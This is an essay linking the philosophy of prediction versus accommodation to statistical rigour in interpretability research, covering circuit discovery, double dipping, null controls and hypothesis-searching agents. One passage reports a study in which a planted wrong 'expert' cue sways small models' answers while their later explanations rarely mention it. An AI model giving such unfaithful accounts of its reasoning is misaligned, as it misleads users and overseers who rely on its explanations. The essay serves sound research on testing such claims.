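Early predictivists, including Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, relied on temporal novelty. A fact is temporally novel if nobody knew it when the theorist constructed the theory. This criterion makes the strength of evidence depend implausibly on dates. Long before Einstein developed general relativity, astronomers knew that Newton's theory did not fully account for the gradual shift in the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun. Scientists still regard this shift as important evidence for Einstein's theory. Worrall asked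 why it should matter whether somebody discovered the evidence before or after the theory.

He and Elie Zahar proposed use-novelty instead. Evidence is use-novel for a hypothesis if nobody used it to construct the hypothesis, even if it was already known. Mercury's orbit then supports relativity just as a prediction would, provided that Einstein did not use the orbit to construct the theory. Most philosophers in the debate now mean use-novelty when they speak of prediction.

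Whether a result was used to build a theory is harder to establish than when the result was found. Worrall and Giere studied the same episode in Fresnel's work and disagreed about whether the straight-edge pattern was use-novel, meaning that Fresnel had not used it to build his theory. Mayo thinks the prize committee cared instead about how closely the theory fit the measurements. Fresnel had measured the bands 125 times, and in 115 cases his theory was within a hundredth of a millimetre of the observed value. The largest error was five hundredths. Such close and repeated agreement would have been very improbable if the theory were badly wrong, and one can see this without reconstructing how Fresnel arrived at the theory.

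Jarrett Leplin objected on principle that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions do not seem related to the theory's standing in a way that could make them pivotal. If they were, the same evidence could support a theory when one scientist proposed it and fail to support the identical theory when another did. A theorist who knew a result might also have shaped the theory to fit it without noticing, and then even the theorist could not say whether the result had been used to build the theory.

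On the other side, Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly collects some evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then announces a "prediction" that this evidence will appear. She seems to have misled people about how far to trust the theory, as well as about when she collected the evidence. That makes sense only if the theory's history has some bearing on how far to trust it.

Most philosophers reconcile the two intuitions with weak predictivism. On this view, prediction matters only as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or a theory without arbitrary adjustments. Someone who can check for that feature directly does not need to know whether the evidence was predicted. Strong predictivism, which is much less popular, holds that prediction is better in itself. Dellsén objects that no current theory of justification gives a role to how a hypothesis originated.

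### What a successful prediction is a sign of

Patrick Maher imagines two people who each list the results of 100 coin tosses. The first has seen 99 of the tosses, which form no obvious pattern. She lists those results and predicts that the last toss will be heads. The second predicts the same 100 results before anyone tosses the coin, and the first 99 turn out as he said. Both have proposed the same hypothesis, and the same 99 results agree with it, yet we would trust the second person about the last toss and treat the first person's answer as a guess.

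Maher's explanation is that the second person probably has a reliable method of predicting the tosses. Suppose we initially put the chance of this at one in a trillion. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. The successes therefore multiply the odds that the method is reliable by about 6.3 × 10²⁹, from a trillion to one against to roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour. We learn nothing about the first person's method from her 99 correct answers, since anyone can repeat what they have seen.

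Howson and the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disputed Maher's analysis. As Hudson sets out their calculation, it also makes the second person's last prediction almost certain, but because of that person's track record. In *Howson and Franklin on Prediction* (1993), Maher insisted that evidence typically confirms a hypothesis more if someone predicted it. The two sides agree about how much to trust each person but disagree about whether to call the extra evidence about the person's method a benefit of prediction. Douglas and Magnus report a complication from Eric Barnes, who imagines a large community of people all trying to predict the tosses. If the community is big enough, one of them will succeed by luck, and the successful predictor looks like a lottery winner.

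Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. One person still predicted the tosses and the other still saw them, but both now say that the last toss will continue the pattern, and we have little or no reason to trust one more than the other. Lange concludes that what matters is whether the hypothesis is an arbitrary conjunction, meaning a string of claims in which evidence for one doesn't make the next more credible. An irregular list of tosses looks like such a string, and only the predictor's success suggests that the tosses are connected. In the alternating list, anyone can see the connection. Lange thinks that theorists who accommodate data tend to produce arbitrary conjunctions because they can add a new claim for each awkward fact.

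Peter Lipton argues that results used to build a theory support it less because theorists may fudge the theory to fit them. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed that burning substances release a material called phlogiston learned that some substances gain weight when they burn. They could accommodate this by giving phlogiston a negative weight, which made little sense given what else they knew about matter. Theorists have no motive to distort a theory in this way for a result they are not trying to fit. Other scientists can inspect the finished theory for fudging, but scientists can misjudge how well their own theories hang together. When they do, knowing that a theory was made to fit a result is a useful warning.

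Worrall gives the most exact account of which part of a theory can be supported by the data used to build it. He divides a theory into a core and more specific claims that set the values the core leaves open. For example, light from a sodium lamp that passes through two narrow slits forms bright and dark fringes on a screen. The core theory that light is a wave does not specify the wavelength, so the experimenter calculates it from the fringes. If the slits are 0.5 millimetres apart, the screen is 1,000 millimetres away and the bright fringes are 1.18 millimetres apart, the wavelength is 0.5 × 1.18 / 1,000 = 0.00059 millimetres.

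The measured spacing supports this wavelength only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave. It does not support the wave theory itself, because a different spacing would have led to a different wavelength. But once the experimenter has fixed the wavelength, the theory predicts the pattern that the same light will form behind a single slit. Nothing is left to adjust, so a correct prediction supports both the wavelength and the theory.

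Data can also support a theory's core directly if they follow from it without adjustment. For example, some planets sometimes appear to reverse their motion across the sky. Copernicus's core claim that the Earth and the other planets orbit the sun implies this, because the Earth periodically passes other planets. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add extra circles to get the same effect. Both groups already knew of the reversals, so Worrall judges support by whether the theory needed the data to set some part of it, rather than by when anyone learned of them. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), he argues that this test also gives the right analysis of the coin examples, that Lange's suggestion fails, and that Maher's view is a less well formulated version of his own.

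### Overfitting and the two scientists

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, locate the problem in noisy data. Measurements include random errors, so a curve that passes through every point has fitted the errors as well as the pattern, and it will predict new points badly. This is overfitting. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how accurately a model will predict new data from the same source:

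score of M = log Pr(data | L(M)) − k

Here M is a family of curves, such as all straight lines, L(M) is the member of the family that fits the data best, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line has two, its slope and its height. Suppose the best straight line gives the data a log probability of −20 and the best curve from an eight-parameter family gives −17. The curve fits better, but it scores −17 − 8 = −25 while the line scores −20 − 2 = −22, so we should expect the line to predict better.

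Hitchcock and Sober compare two imaginary scientists with the same data, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny proposes her theory after seeing only the first part of the data, then accurately predicts the rest. Annie proposes hers after seeing all of it. If both propose the same theory, or if we can calculate and compare their theories' scores, it doesn't matter that Penny predicted data Annie had already seen. If we don't know what the theories say or how they were built, Penny's success gives us reason to expect her theory to predict better than Annie's, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the second part.

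Accommodation sometimes carries almost no such risk. In another of their examples, Marsha measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres on the tape, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Her risk is low because she has only one parameter to set and a good instrument for measuring it.

Douglas and Magnus accept this account for inferences from measurements to a pattern but doubt that Akaike's formula can replace prediction in general. The formula relies on assumptions that it cannot be used to check. It also depends on how we group curves into families. Someone can take a complicated curve, fix the values of all but one of its coefficients, and present the result as a model with a single parameter. No formal rule determines when this is legitimate. For an explanatory theory, it is often unclear what the parameters are, so they cannot be counted. A successful prediction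 still gives some assurance against overfitting in such cases.

The number of adjustable parameters is also a rough guide to the risk of overfitting. *Model Selection* argues that a preference for simplicity stands in for background facts about the case, and that the danger of overfitting grows with the number of hypotheses a model contains. *What is overfitting* (2021), which links overfitting in machine learning to the null support thesis, discusses "benign" overfitting, where a system fits noisy data exactly and still does well on new data. This is puzzling only if one expects simpler models to generalise better. A fresh test directly measures how well an explanation does on new examples.

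Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. A theory implies certain data as a matter of logic, but we can ask why the theorist chose a theory that implies them. One possible answer is that the theorist's methods aim reliably at the truth, as a good archer aims at a target. The theory's success is evidence of a good aim only if the theorist did not design it to fit the data, since otherwise the design explains the success. White is one of the few defenders of strong predictivism. He believes that theories not designed to fit the data would keep this advantage even for someone who had all the available evidence, because scientists do not know exactly how reliable their own methods and instruments are.

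### The case against giving prediction extra weight

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He pointed out that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some reason for it, and the data then add to that reason, whereas a hypothesis proposed merely because it fits the data has only that fit in its favour. If the early hypothesis was just a guess, Keynes thought, it gains no extra support from having come before the data.

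Howson made this point with a calculation that doesn't depend on who thought of what, or when. Suppose that two rival theories each have a probability of 0.3. The first implies a particular result. The second leaves a number open, with ten equally probable values, only one of which implies the result, so the version with that value starts with a probability of 0.03. After the result, both the first theory and the fitted version of the second agree with it perfectly, but the first is still ten times as probable.

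The same numbers are consistent with much of what Worrall says. The result made the fitted version more probable by eliminating the other nine values. But the two theories started out equally probable, and the one with the open number is now only a tenth as probable as its rival, even though its surviving version fits the result equally well. This is because the open number could have taken any of ten values, so the theory gave the result only a one-in-ten chance.

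Keynes and Howson attacked the claim that prediction has intrinsic value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they wrote before anyone had distinguished that claim from weak predictivism. White regards the weak version as uncontroversial. The remaining practical question is whether readers can see a theory's prior support and adjustments directly or have to infer them from its history.

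Accommodation can even have an advantage. Dellsén argues that scientists who already have a hypothesis may be tempted to manipulate or fabricate data in its favour, while those who design a hypothesis to fit existing data had no such reason to tamper with the data. So unless we are already certain that nobody manipulated the data, learning that a hypothesis was designed to fit them gives us more reason to trust the data, and this makes the hypothesis more probable. Dellsén does not think this cancels the advantages of prediction. A theory can gain from both, and he suggests that an ideal scientific community would contain some people who predict and others who accommodate.

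Mayo makes a related point that doesn't assume fraud. A scientist who knows what a theory predicts can go wrong in reporting or interpreting a new result, just as a theorist can go wrong in fitting a theory to a known result. Someone testing a mechanism on fresh prompts might see that a few gave the wrong answer and only then discard them as badly worded.

### What the motivating examples can support in a mechanism claim

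These philosophers mostly discuss physics, chemistry and statistics, so what follows extends their reasoning to trained models and is not a result they report. Suppose a researcher runs 40 prompts from one template through a model with 144 attention heads, ablates each head in turn, and ranks the heads by how far the logit difference falls. They then add heads to a circuit from the top of the ranking until faithfulness reaches 0.8, which takes 12 heads. They label each of these heads according to where it attends on the same prompts, such as "finds the repeated name", and propose an order in which the heads act. The same 40 prompts have therefore determined the heads, the cutoff, the labels and the order.

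The measured effects are like Mayo's class average. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.8 on the 40 prompts, then those prompts fully establish that average, provided the code is correct, and new prompts would add no evidence about it.

The researcher can use the 40 prompts to estimate the head's average effect on all sentences from the template. If the effect varies across the prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5 / √40, or about 0.08, so the average for the template is probably between 0.64 and 0.96. This assumes that the researcher drew the prompts at random from the template's possible sentences and did not single out the head because its effect on these prompts was unusually large. The second assumption may be false for a head near the cutoff.

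The faithfulness of 0.8 gives the explanation almost no support. The researcher kept adding heads until the circuit reached that figure, and would eventually have reached it even if the behaviour were spread across every head in the model. Giere's conclusion is therefore right here, because the fit would have occurred whether or not a small circuit exists. But the researcher did not fix the number of heads in advance. Reaching 0.8 could have taken 100 heads, so the fact that it took 12 is some evidence that a few heads produce most of the behaviour on these prompts. The strength of that evidence depends on how many heads would be needed in a model without such a circuit.

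The 40 prompts give the choice of heads conditional support in Worrall's sense. If a small, stable group of heads carries out the task across the template, the prompts are good evidence about which heads belong to it. They are much weaker evidence that such a group exists, because ranking heads by effect would have produced a list of 12 even if different heads mattered for different sentences.

Labels are more exposed to this problem. Suppose the researcher could have given one head any of 20 labels, all equally probable at the outset, and that 5 of them imply the attention pattern on the 40 prompts while the other 15 rule it out. If the correct label is among the 20, the prompts raise the probability of each of the 5 remaining labels from 5 per cent to 20 per cent. The prompts support all 5 equally, so the researcher must have some other reason for choosing one of them. That reason may be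 a good one. If researchers have already established that heads of this type exist in similar models, the label has the independent ground that Keynes described and deserves a higher probability from the start.

The motivating examples give the least support to the proposed order of steps, which joins the 12 labels into one procedure. Lange's question is whether anything ties the labels together. If the researcher worked out each label separately and then wrote a story to connect them, evidence for one label does little to support the next. A procedure has more support if the labels follow from it, or if it implies something the researcher did not use. Wang and colleagues had a result of this second kind when they repeated the other name and GPT-2 Small made more errors. The result follows from the idea that the model discards duplicated names, without any choice of heads or cutoff, so in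 Worrall's terms it supports the core of the account.

Readers may not be able to tell from a finished mechanism claim how much of it came from the examples. The published version names particular heads with particular functions, and every detail is already filled in, like the coefficients of the complicated curve. Readers who could see every cutoff and label the researcher considered would not need to ask how the claim was developed, but those who see only the final version have to use that history as a clue. Hitchcock and Sober make the same point about theories whose scores we can calculate, where we don't need to ask about the history.

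Results from outside the 40 prompts can test the claim even if they are older than it, as long as the researcher did not use them to form it. For example, results from a colleague who ran the model on random tokens a year earlier would then be use-novel. But if the researcher had seen those results, they may have influenced the claim without the researcher noticing. Writing the claim down and then running new prompts avoids this uncertainty.

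### Freedom to adjust

The motivating examples can therefore still support a claim, but how much depends on how freely the researcher could have adjusted the claim to fit them. The ten prompts about Mary and John illustrate how much that support can vary. If the rival hypothesis is that the head attends to one of the two names at random, with equal probability, then each of the 1,024 possible sequences of results has a probability of 1/1,024.

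If the only rule under consideration was "occurs once", the observed sequence was 357 times as probable as under random attention. Suppose instead that the researcher was prepared to adopt any of four rules, all equally probable beforehand: the head attends to the name that occurs once, the name that comes first, the name that occurs twice or the name that comes last. Two of these imply the observed results and the other two imply the opposite. Averaged over the four, the observed sequence was about 179 times as probable as under random attention, so choosing the rule after seeing the results halved this ratio. The ten prompts remain strong evidence that the head follows one of the two rules that fit.

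Suppose instead that the researcher was willing to make a separate exception for every prompt, with either name equally probable each time. They could then have matched any of the 1,024 sequences, and the average probability of the observed sequence is 1/1,024, the same as under random attention. Their final account still fits all ten prompts, but the fit gives no reason to prefer their approach to chance. A claim with 12 heads, a cutoff and 12 labels falls between these cases. To determine where, we would need to know which other heads, cutoffs and labels the researcher would have accepted.

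## How searching for a mechanism weakens a test on the same examples

A severe test is one that a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. Mayo relied on this idea in her reply to Giere. It applies to the whole procedure that led to a result, including any search for a hypothesis that fits. We judge a test's severity by how often the same procedure would have produced a pass if the proposed mechanism did not exist.

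Suppose a researcher is looking for a head in GPT-2 Small that attends to the name that occurs once. Suppose also that the model has no such head, and that each of its 144 heads favours that name on half of all prompts by chance. If the researcher picks one head before seeing any results and tests it on 5 prompts, the probability that it favours the name on all of them is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent. Passing this test would therefore be fairly good evidence that a head attends to that name.

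Now suppose the researcher runs all 144 heads on the 5 prompts and picks one that matches every time. We should expect 144/32 = 4.5 heads to do so by chance. The probability of at least one is 1 − (31/32)¹⁴⁴, or about 99 per cent, so a false hypothesis is almost certain to pass. With 10 prompts, the expected number falls to 144/1,024, or 0.14, and the probability of at least one is about 13 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a head chosen in advance.

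Each time the number of candidates doubles, the researcher needs one more prompt to keep the risk of a chance fit about the same, so searching 144 heads needs roughly seven more prompts than testing one. If the researcher also tries 20 patterns on each head, there are 2,880 combinations, and the chance that at least one fits all 10 prompts rises from 13 to about 94 per cent.

These figures assume that matches are independent across heads and across prompts. Real heads can break both assumptions. GPT-2 Small has groups of heads that behave alike, such as the name movers, so chance matches would tend to come in clusters. The expected number of matches on 5 prompts would still be 4.5, but the chance of at least one would be lower than 99 per cent. Dependence between prompts distorts the figures more. If all 10 prompts come from one template and the heads respond only to the template, the prompts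 amount to a single prompt, and about 72 heads will match on all 10.

### What fresh examples add

The search does not weaken a test on prompts that played no part in it. A head that matched the first 5 prompts by luck has a 1/32 chance of matching 5 fresh ones, the same as a head chosen in advance. If the researcher tests four such heads on the fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 12 per cent, so the number of candidates tested at this stage still matters.

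Fresh examples also let us put an upper limit on how often the mechanism fails. If it fails on a proportion p of inputs, the probability of no failures in 20 fresh examples is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.14. So after 20 successes in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most about 14 per cent. After 60 successes in a row the limit is about 5 per cent, and after about 300 it is 1 per cent. If the mechanism had failed on one of the first 20 examples, the limit would have been about 22 per cent.

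This calculation requires the researcher to draw the fresh examples at random from the inputs the claim covers and to keep the claim the same. If the researcher revises the claim to deal with a failure, the 20 examples become motivating examples, and the count for the revised claim restarts at zero.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long faced this problem because a brain scan measures thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and researchers analyse only some of them in detail. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against "double dipping", which means using the same data to select something and then analyse it. Double dipping distorts the results unless they would be independent of the selection criterion if there were no real effect. When they applied widely used analyses to pure noise, they found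 effects that did not exist.

A simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how this happens. The simulated brain region responds equally to conditions A and B, but not to C or D. The analysis selects voxels that respond more to A than to D, then compares A with B in the same data. A appears to produce a stronger response than B (p < 0.01) because the selection favours voxels where noise happened to raise the response to A, with no similar effect for B. The false difference disappears when independent data determine the region. A researcher could easily think the comparison was safe because the selection didn't involve B.

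*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example with individual neurons. A treatment leaves the average firing rate of a population unchanged, but a few neurons fire more afterwards and others less. The researchers then group the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that those that started low went up. Noise alone can produce this result, because it probably lowered any unusually low first reading, and the next reading will tend to be higher even if the treatment does nothing.

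The same thing happens when researchers rank attention heads by their measured effects. In the earlier example with 40 prompts, the standard error of a head's average effect was about 0.08. Suppose that none of the 144 heads had any effect and that their errors were independent and normally distributed. The largest measured effect would then be about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average, or 0.21. On another 40 prompts, the same head's expected effect would be zero. Selection cannot explain a measured effect of 0.8, but it could explain an effect of 0.2 in a head that only just made it into the circuit.

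*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity significantly predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis failed to correct for the number of comparisons. If a scan has 10,000 voxels and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about 500 will appear significant by chance.

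The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of tests. With 144 heads, a threshold of 5 per cent becomes 0.035 per cent. Ten matches in a row do not meet it, but 12 do, because the probability of 12 by chance is 1/4,096, or 0.024 per cent.

Researchers can make this correction only if they know how many tests they ran, and often they don't. According to *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, they may alternate between looking at data and testing them for months, until they lose track of which came first. The same paper praises an early study by Höfel and Jacobsen for admitting that "time windows were chosen after inspection of difference waves". Such choices can change the conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which different research groups analysed the same brain data to answer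 the same question and got different results.

Someone studying a circuit has similar freedom. With three ways to ablate a head, four measures of performance and two cutoffs, there are 24 possible analyses. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a favourable result by luck, the chance of at least one such result would be 71 per cent. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but readers cannot estimate it if they see only the published analysis.

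Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses "circular" more broadly, to include presenting existing knowledge as a new discovery. Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than 3,000 network neuroscience studies over a decade, and recommends testing proposed discoveries against benchmark models that already include what is known.

### Null controls and a model's explanations of its answers

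Researchers can also use a null control to find out how easily a good result arises without the proposed mechanism. They run the same analysis where the mechanism or variable is absent and compare the results. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this when they compared BERT's neurons with random directions.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used null controls to study how language models explain answers they have already given. A model might draw on the information that produced the answer, or it might make up a plausible reason from the answer alone. To tell these apart, Eftekharizadeh needed answers with a known cause, so the study added a cue to the start of multiple-choice questions: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong.

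The cue raised the rate at which three small models (Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B) chose X by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when Eftekharizadeh asked the models why they had chosen X, their explanations attributed the choice to the cue in only 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of cases. This doesn't settle the question, because the cue might influence an explanation that never mentions it.

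To guard against searching for a favourable result, Eftekharizadeh divided the 2,116 questions into three sets before the experiments. A fixed rule based on each question's identifier put 202 in a development set, 298 in a selection set and 1,616 in a test set. Eftekharizadeh could revise the methods on the development questions, checked the finished version on the selection questions, and analysed the test set only once for each model. The software blocked repeats of a completed test run. The study also reports the methods abandoned during development.

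Eftekharizadeh examined three kinds of evidence often used to argue that a model uses some piece of information. One is attribution, where a few components account for most of an effect. In earlier work with a different cue, 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as randomly chosen components of the same kind in the same layers. For the explanation, the ratio was 2.42 on one subset of questions but 1.85 on an independent one, below the protocol's minimum of 2.

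Another kind of evidence is transport, where copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation changes the explanation. Eftekharizadeh measured the change in the probabilities for the explanation's first word, on a scale where 1 is the change from switching the cue to a different wrong option. Copying the activations gave 0.194, but copying activations from a run with the other cue gave 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting foreign activations, regardless of the cue. This was partly because the copied activations had landed on the wrong words. After Eftekharizadeh corrected this, the part of the effect that depended on the cue was −0.0017, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

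The main experiments concerned recoverability, which means that researchers can read a piece of information from a model's activations. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in the activations that represented which option the cue named. These directions accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation between cues on questions left out of the fit. Removing the part of the activations along such a direction would then show whether the explanation depended on it.

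This test had two null controls. One was a random direction with the same statistical spread as the model's activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure after Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels recording which option each cue named.

The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where removing the fitted direction moved the probabilities by 0.0028, or 0.28 per cent of the effect of switching the cue. This was tiny, but reliably above zero and above the effect of removing the random direction in all three runs. Someone who had used only the random direction as a control would have concluded that the explanation depends on the cue. However, the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, which was above the limit of half that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance.

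The scrambled direction contains no information about which option the cue named, but the procedure still builds it from real differences between the model's activations under different cues. That may be why removing it has a similar effect. The control isn't perfect, because scrambling the labels also changes which options appear together in the fitting data, but it is still a much harder test than a random direction.

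Eftekharizadeh later added a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the fitted direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the selection questions, which was reliably above zero, but an effect of −0.0006 on the test questions, with an interval that included zero. Without the separate test set, Eftekharizadeh could have published the first figure as the finding.

The same model produced the study's only pass. Eftekharizadeh replaced the part of the activations along the fitted direction with its value under the other cue, instead of removing it. The effect was 0.00047, which exceeded both controls in all three runs and met every condition fixed in advance. But the replacement changed the activations about 3 times as much as the scrambled control and 12 times as much as the random one, so the effect may be larger only because the change was larger. Switching the cue also changes whether the expert agrees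 with the answer the model is explaining, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that agreement from the effect of the option's identity.

Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with both problems and did not change the criterion. It was also one pass among eight combinations of model and intervention. The failures don't show that the explanations ignore the cue, since the models might use it in a way that these interventions don't affect. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that nobody has established the dependence along the pathways tested.

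### Testing published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues applied statistical tests to six circuits that other researchers had already described. Two came from programs that a compiler had turned into small transformers, so their circuits were known by construction. The other four came from trained models:

- the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small
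- a "greater-than" circuit in the same model, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
- an induction circuit, which repeats whatever followed a token earlier in the text
- a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function

Shi and colleagues began with three strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. In the independence test, removing the circuit should leave a model whose scores are unrelated to the full model's. In the minimality test, every connection in the circuit should matter. To decide whether a connection mattered, they added random paths to the circuit, removed connections from those paths, and used the resulting changes in performance as a baseline.

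| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit's pass on the minimality test is doubtful because, according to the paper's appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's connections differed significantly from the baseline. Passing the independence test is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that Shi and colleagues detected no relationship, and they did not measure how often the test would miss one.

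Equivalence is a very demanding standard for a small part of a model. The indirect object circuit came closest to meeting it, outperforming GPT-2 Small on 24 per cent of inputs. The failures on minimality matter more in practice. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the indirect object circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness.

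They also ran two tests that were more lenient, comparing each of the four circuits with 100 random ones. A circuit passed the sufficiency test if it was more faithful than at least 96 of the 100 random circuits, which is significantly more than 90 per cent. The indirect object and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits 90 per cent the size of the full model, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits 30 per cent the size of the full model.

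A circuit passed the partial necessity test if removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, and all but the docstring circuit passed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model. But when Shi and colleagues removed parts of the model by replacing their values with values from altered prompts, removing the whole model did less damage than removing just the circuit for the indirect object and greater-than tasks. They concluded that this measure alone cannot establish a circuit's quality.

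These results show that the published circuits are far better than random ones, but that is a low standard for a circuit found by searching. Consider again the 144 heads that match a pattern only by chance. On 10 prompts, the best of them has a 79 per cent chance of matching at least 9 times, while a randomly chosen head has only about a 1 per cent chance. The best head would therefore easily beat a sample of random heads, even though none of the heads has the proposed function. For a fair comparison, the random candidates must go through the same search. Shi and colleagues also kept the original experimental set-ups, so their tests do not show how the circuits perform on different kinds of input.

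### Running the whole search on a randomised network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a control that includes the search. The researcher replaces some or all of the trained network's weights with random ones, applies the complete method to the result, and repeats this B times. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

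With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is 1/101, or about 0.0099. If the method includes ranking heads and choosing a cutoff, the researcher runs those steps on the randomised networks too, and so does not need to calculate how much they inflate the score. Choices the researcher makes by hand are harder to repeat on each network.

The paper reports experiments with probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, also did better than guessing, but only those on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the randomised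 networks.

The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already in the numbers that represent each token, and it remains after a pass through random layers. A probe can therefore find information that the trained layers did not compute.

A third experiment had a more favourable result. Researchers had found that probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the initial token representations accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the initial representations, and by the end of the network they outperformed the randomised versions by about 25 standard deviations. Training had therefore added some geographical structure,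 though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Randomising only the layers after the token representations, as in this experiment, tests what those layers add. Randomising everything tests whether training contributed anything, and shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have fitted arbitrary ones. The right control depends on the claim. Beating a randomised network shows that training made a difference, but not that the proposed mechanism is correct.

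### Agents that keep trying

Automated agents can now search for mechanisms much faster than people. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes HyVE, an agent that explains what each component of a given circuit does. For each component, HyVE observes the activations, proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it by intervening on the component, and decides whether the results support it. If they don't, it records the rejected hypothesis and proposes another.

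Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers with known circuits, which had 163 components in total. They left out the indirect object task because an agent might remember the published answer. Using whichever language model did best on each measure, HyVE assigned 79 per cent of components to the correct one of five general roles, but its descriptions of what the components did scored only 0.59 out of 1. In a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, it correctly explained up to 8 of the 10 components in a circuit for addition. The stronger language models usually based their initial hypotheses on what they had observed. More of the errors came later, from incomplete test plans, faulty code and hypotheses that the agent never resolved.

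An agent that tries a new hypothesis after each failure gives false hypotheses more chances to pass. If each test has a 10 per cent chance of passing a false hypothesis and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of five false hypotheses passes is 41 per cent. With ten, it is 65 per cent. Eftekharizadeh's protocol counts a "sequence of estimators each abandoned on failure" as a search and rules it out on test data.

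Earlier failures matter even if the final hypothesis passed a good test, because they are evidence about whether the agent can find the right answer. Suppose that for half of all components the agent has a 20 per cent chance of proposing the correct hypothesis on each attempt, and that for the other half it never will. Correct hypotheses always pass and false ones pass 10 per cent of the time. If the agent's first hypothesis passes, it has a 53 per cent chance of being correct. If the first nine fail and the tenth passes, the chance is only about 20 per cent, because after nine failures the agent probably cannot explain this component. A reader who sees only the successful test cannot tell which of these happened.

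The agent also uses each rejected hypothesis to shape the next one, so the inputs that refuted the old hypothesis become motivating examples for the new one. Testing the final hypothesis once on inputs the agent has never used would avoid this problem. If the hypothesis fails and the agent resumes its search, the next test needs new inputs, and the total number of tests should include the failed one. Keeping track of this is easier with an agent than with a person, because software can log every hypothesis and test.

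## What interventions on the original examples can show

An intervention on a motivating example can still produce new evidence. A researcher may have read the prompt, recorded the model's answer and plotted where every head attends, and still not know what the model would answer if one of those heads were ablated. The result of the ablation is therefore use-novel, unless something the researcher used to propose the mechanism guaranteed it.

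### Old inputs and new results

In the post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a small model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. If "urs" was followed by "ley" earlier in a text, an induction head at a later "urs" attends to that "ley" and makes the model more likely to predict it again. The researchers examined the attention patterns of the second-layer heads on the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley" and chose two heads that seemed to do this. They then ablated these heads by replacing their outputs with their outputs on unrelated text. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 0.160 to 0.213.

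The attention patterns did not guarantee this result, because a head can attend to a token without the rest of the model using what it copies. In that case the loss would have stayed at 0.160. The researchers measured the loss on web text, but an ablation on the Dursley text would also have been use-novel, because they had not chosen the heads by ablating them. The result is good evidence that the two heads matter for these predictions, but weaker evidence that they matter because they copy a repeated token, since ablating them also removes anything else they do.

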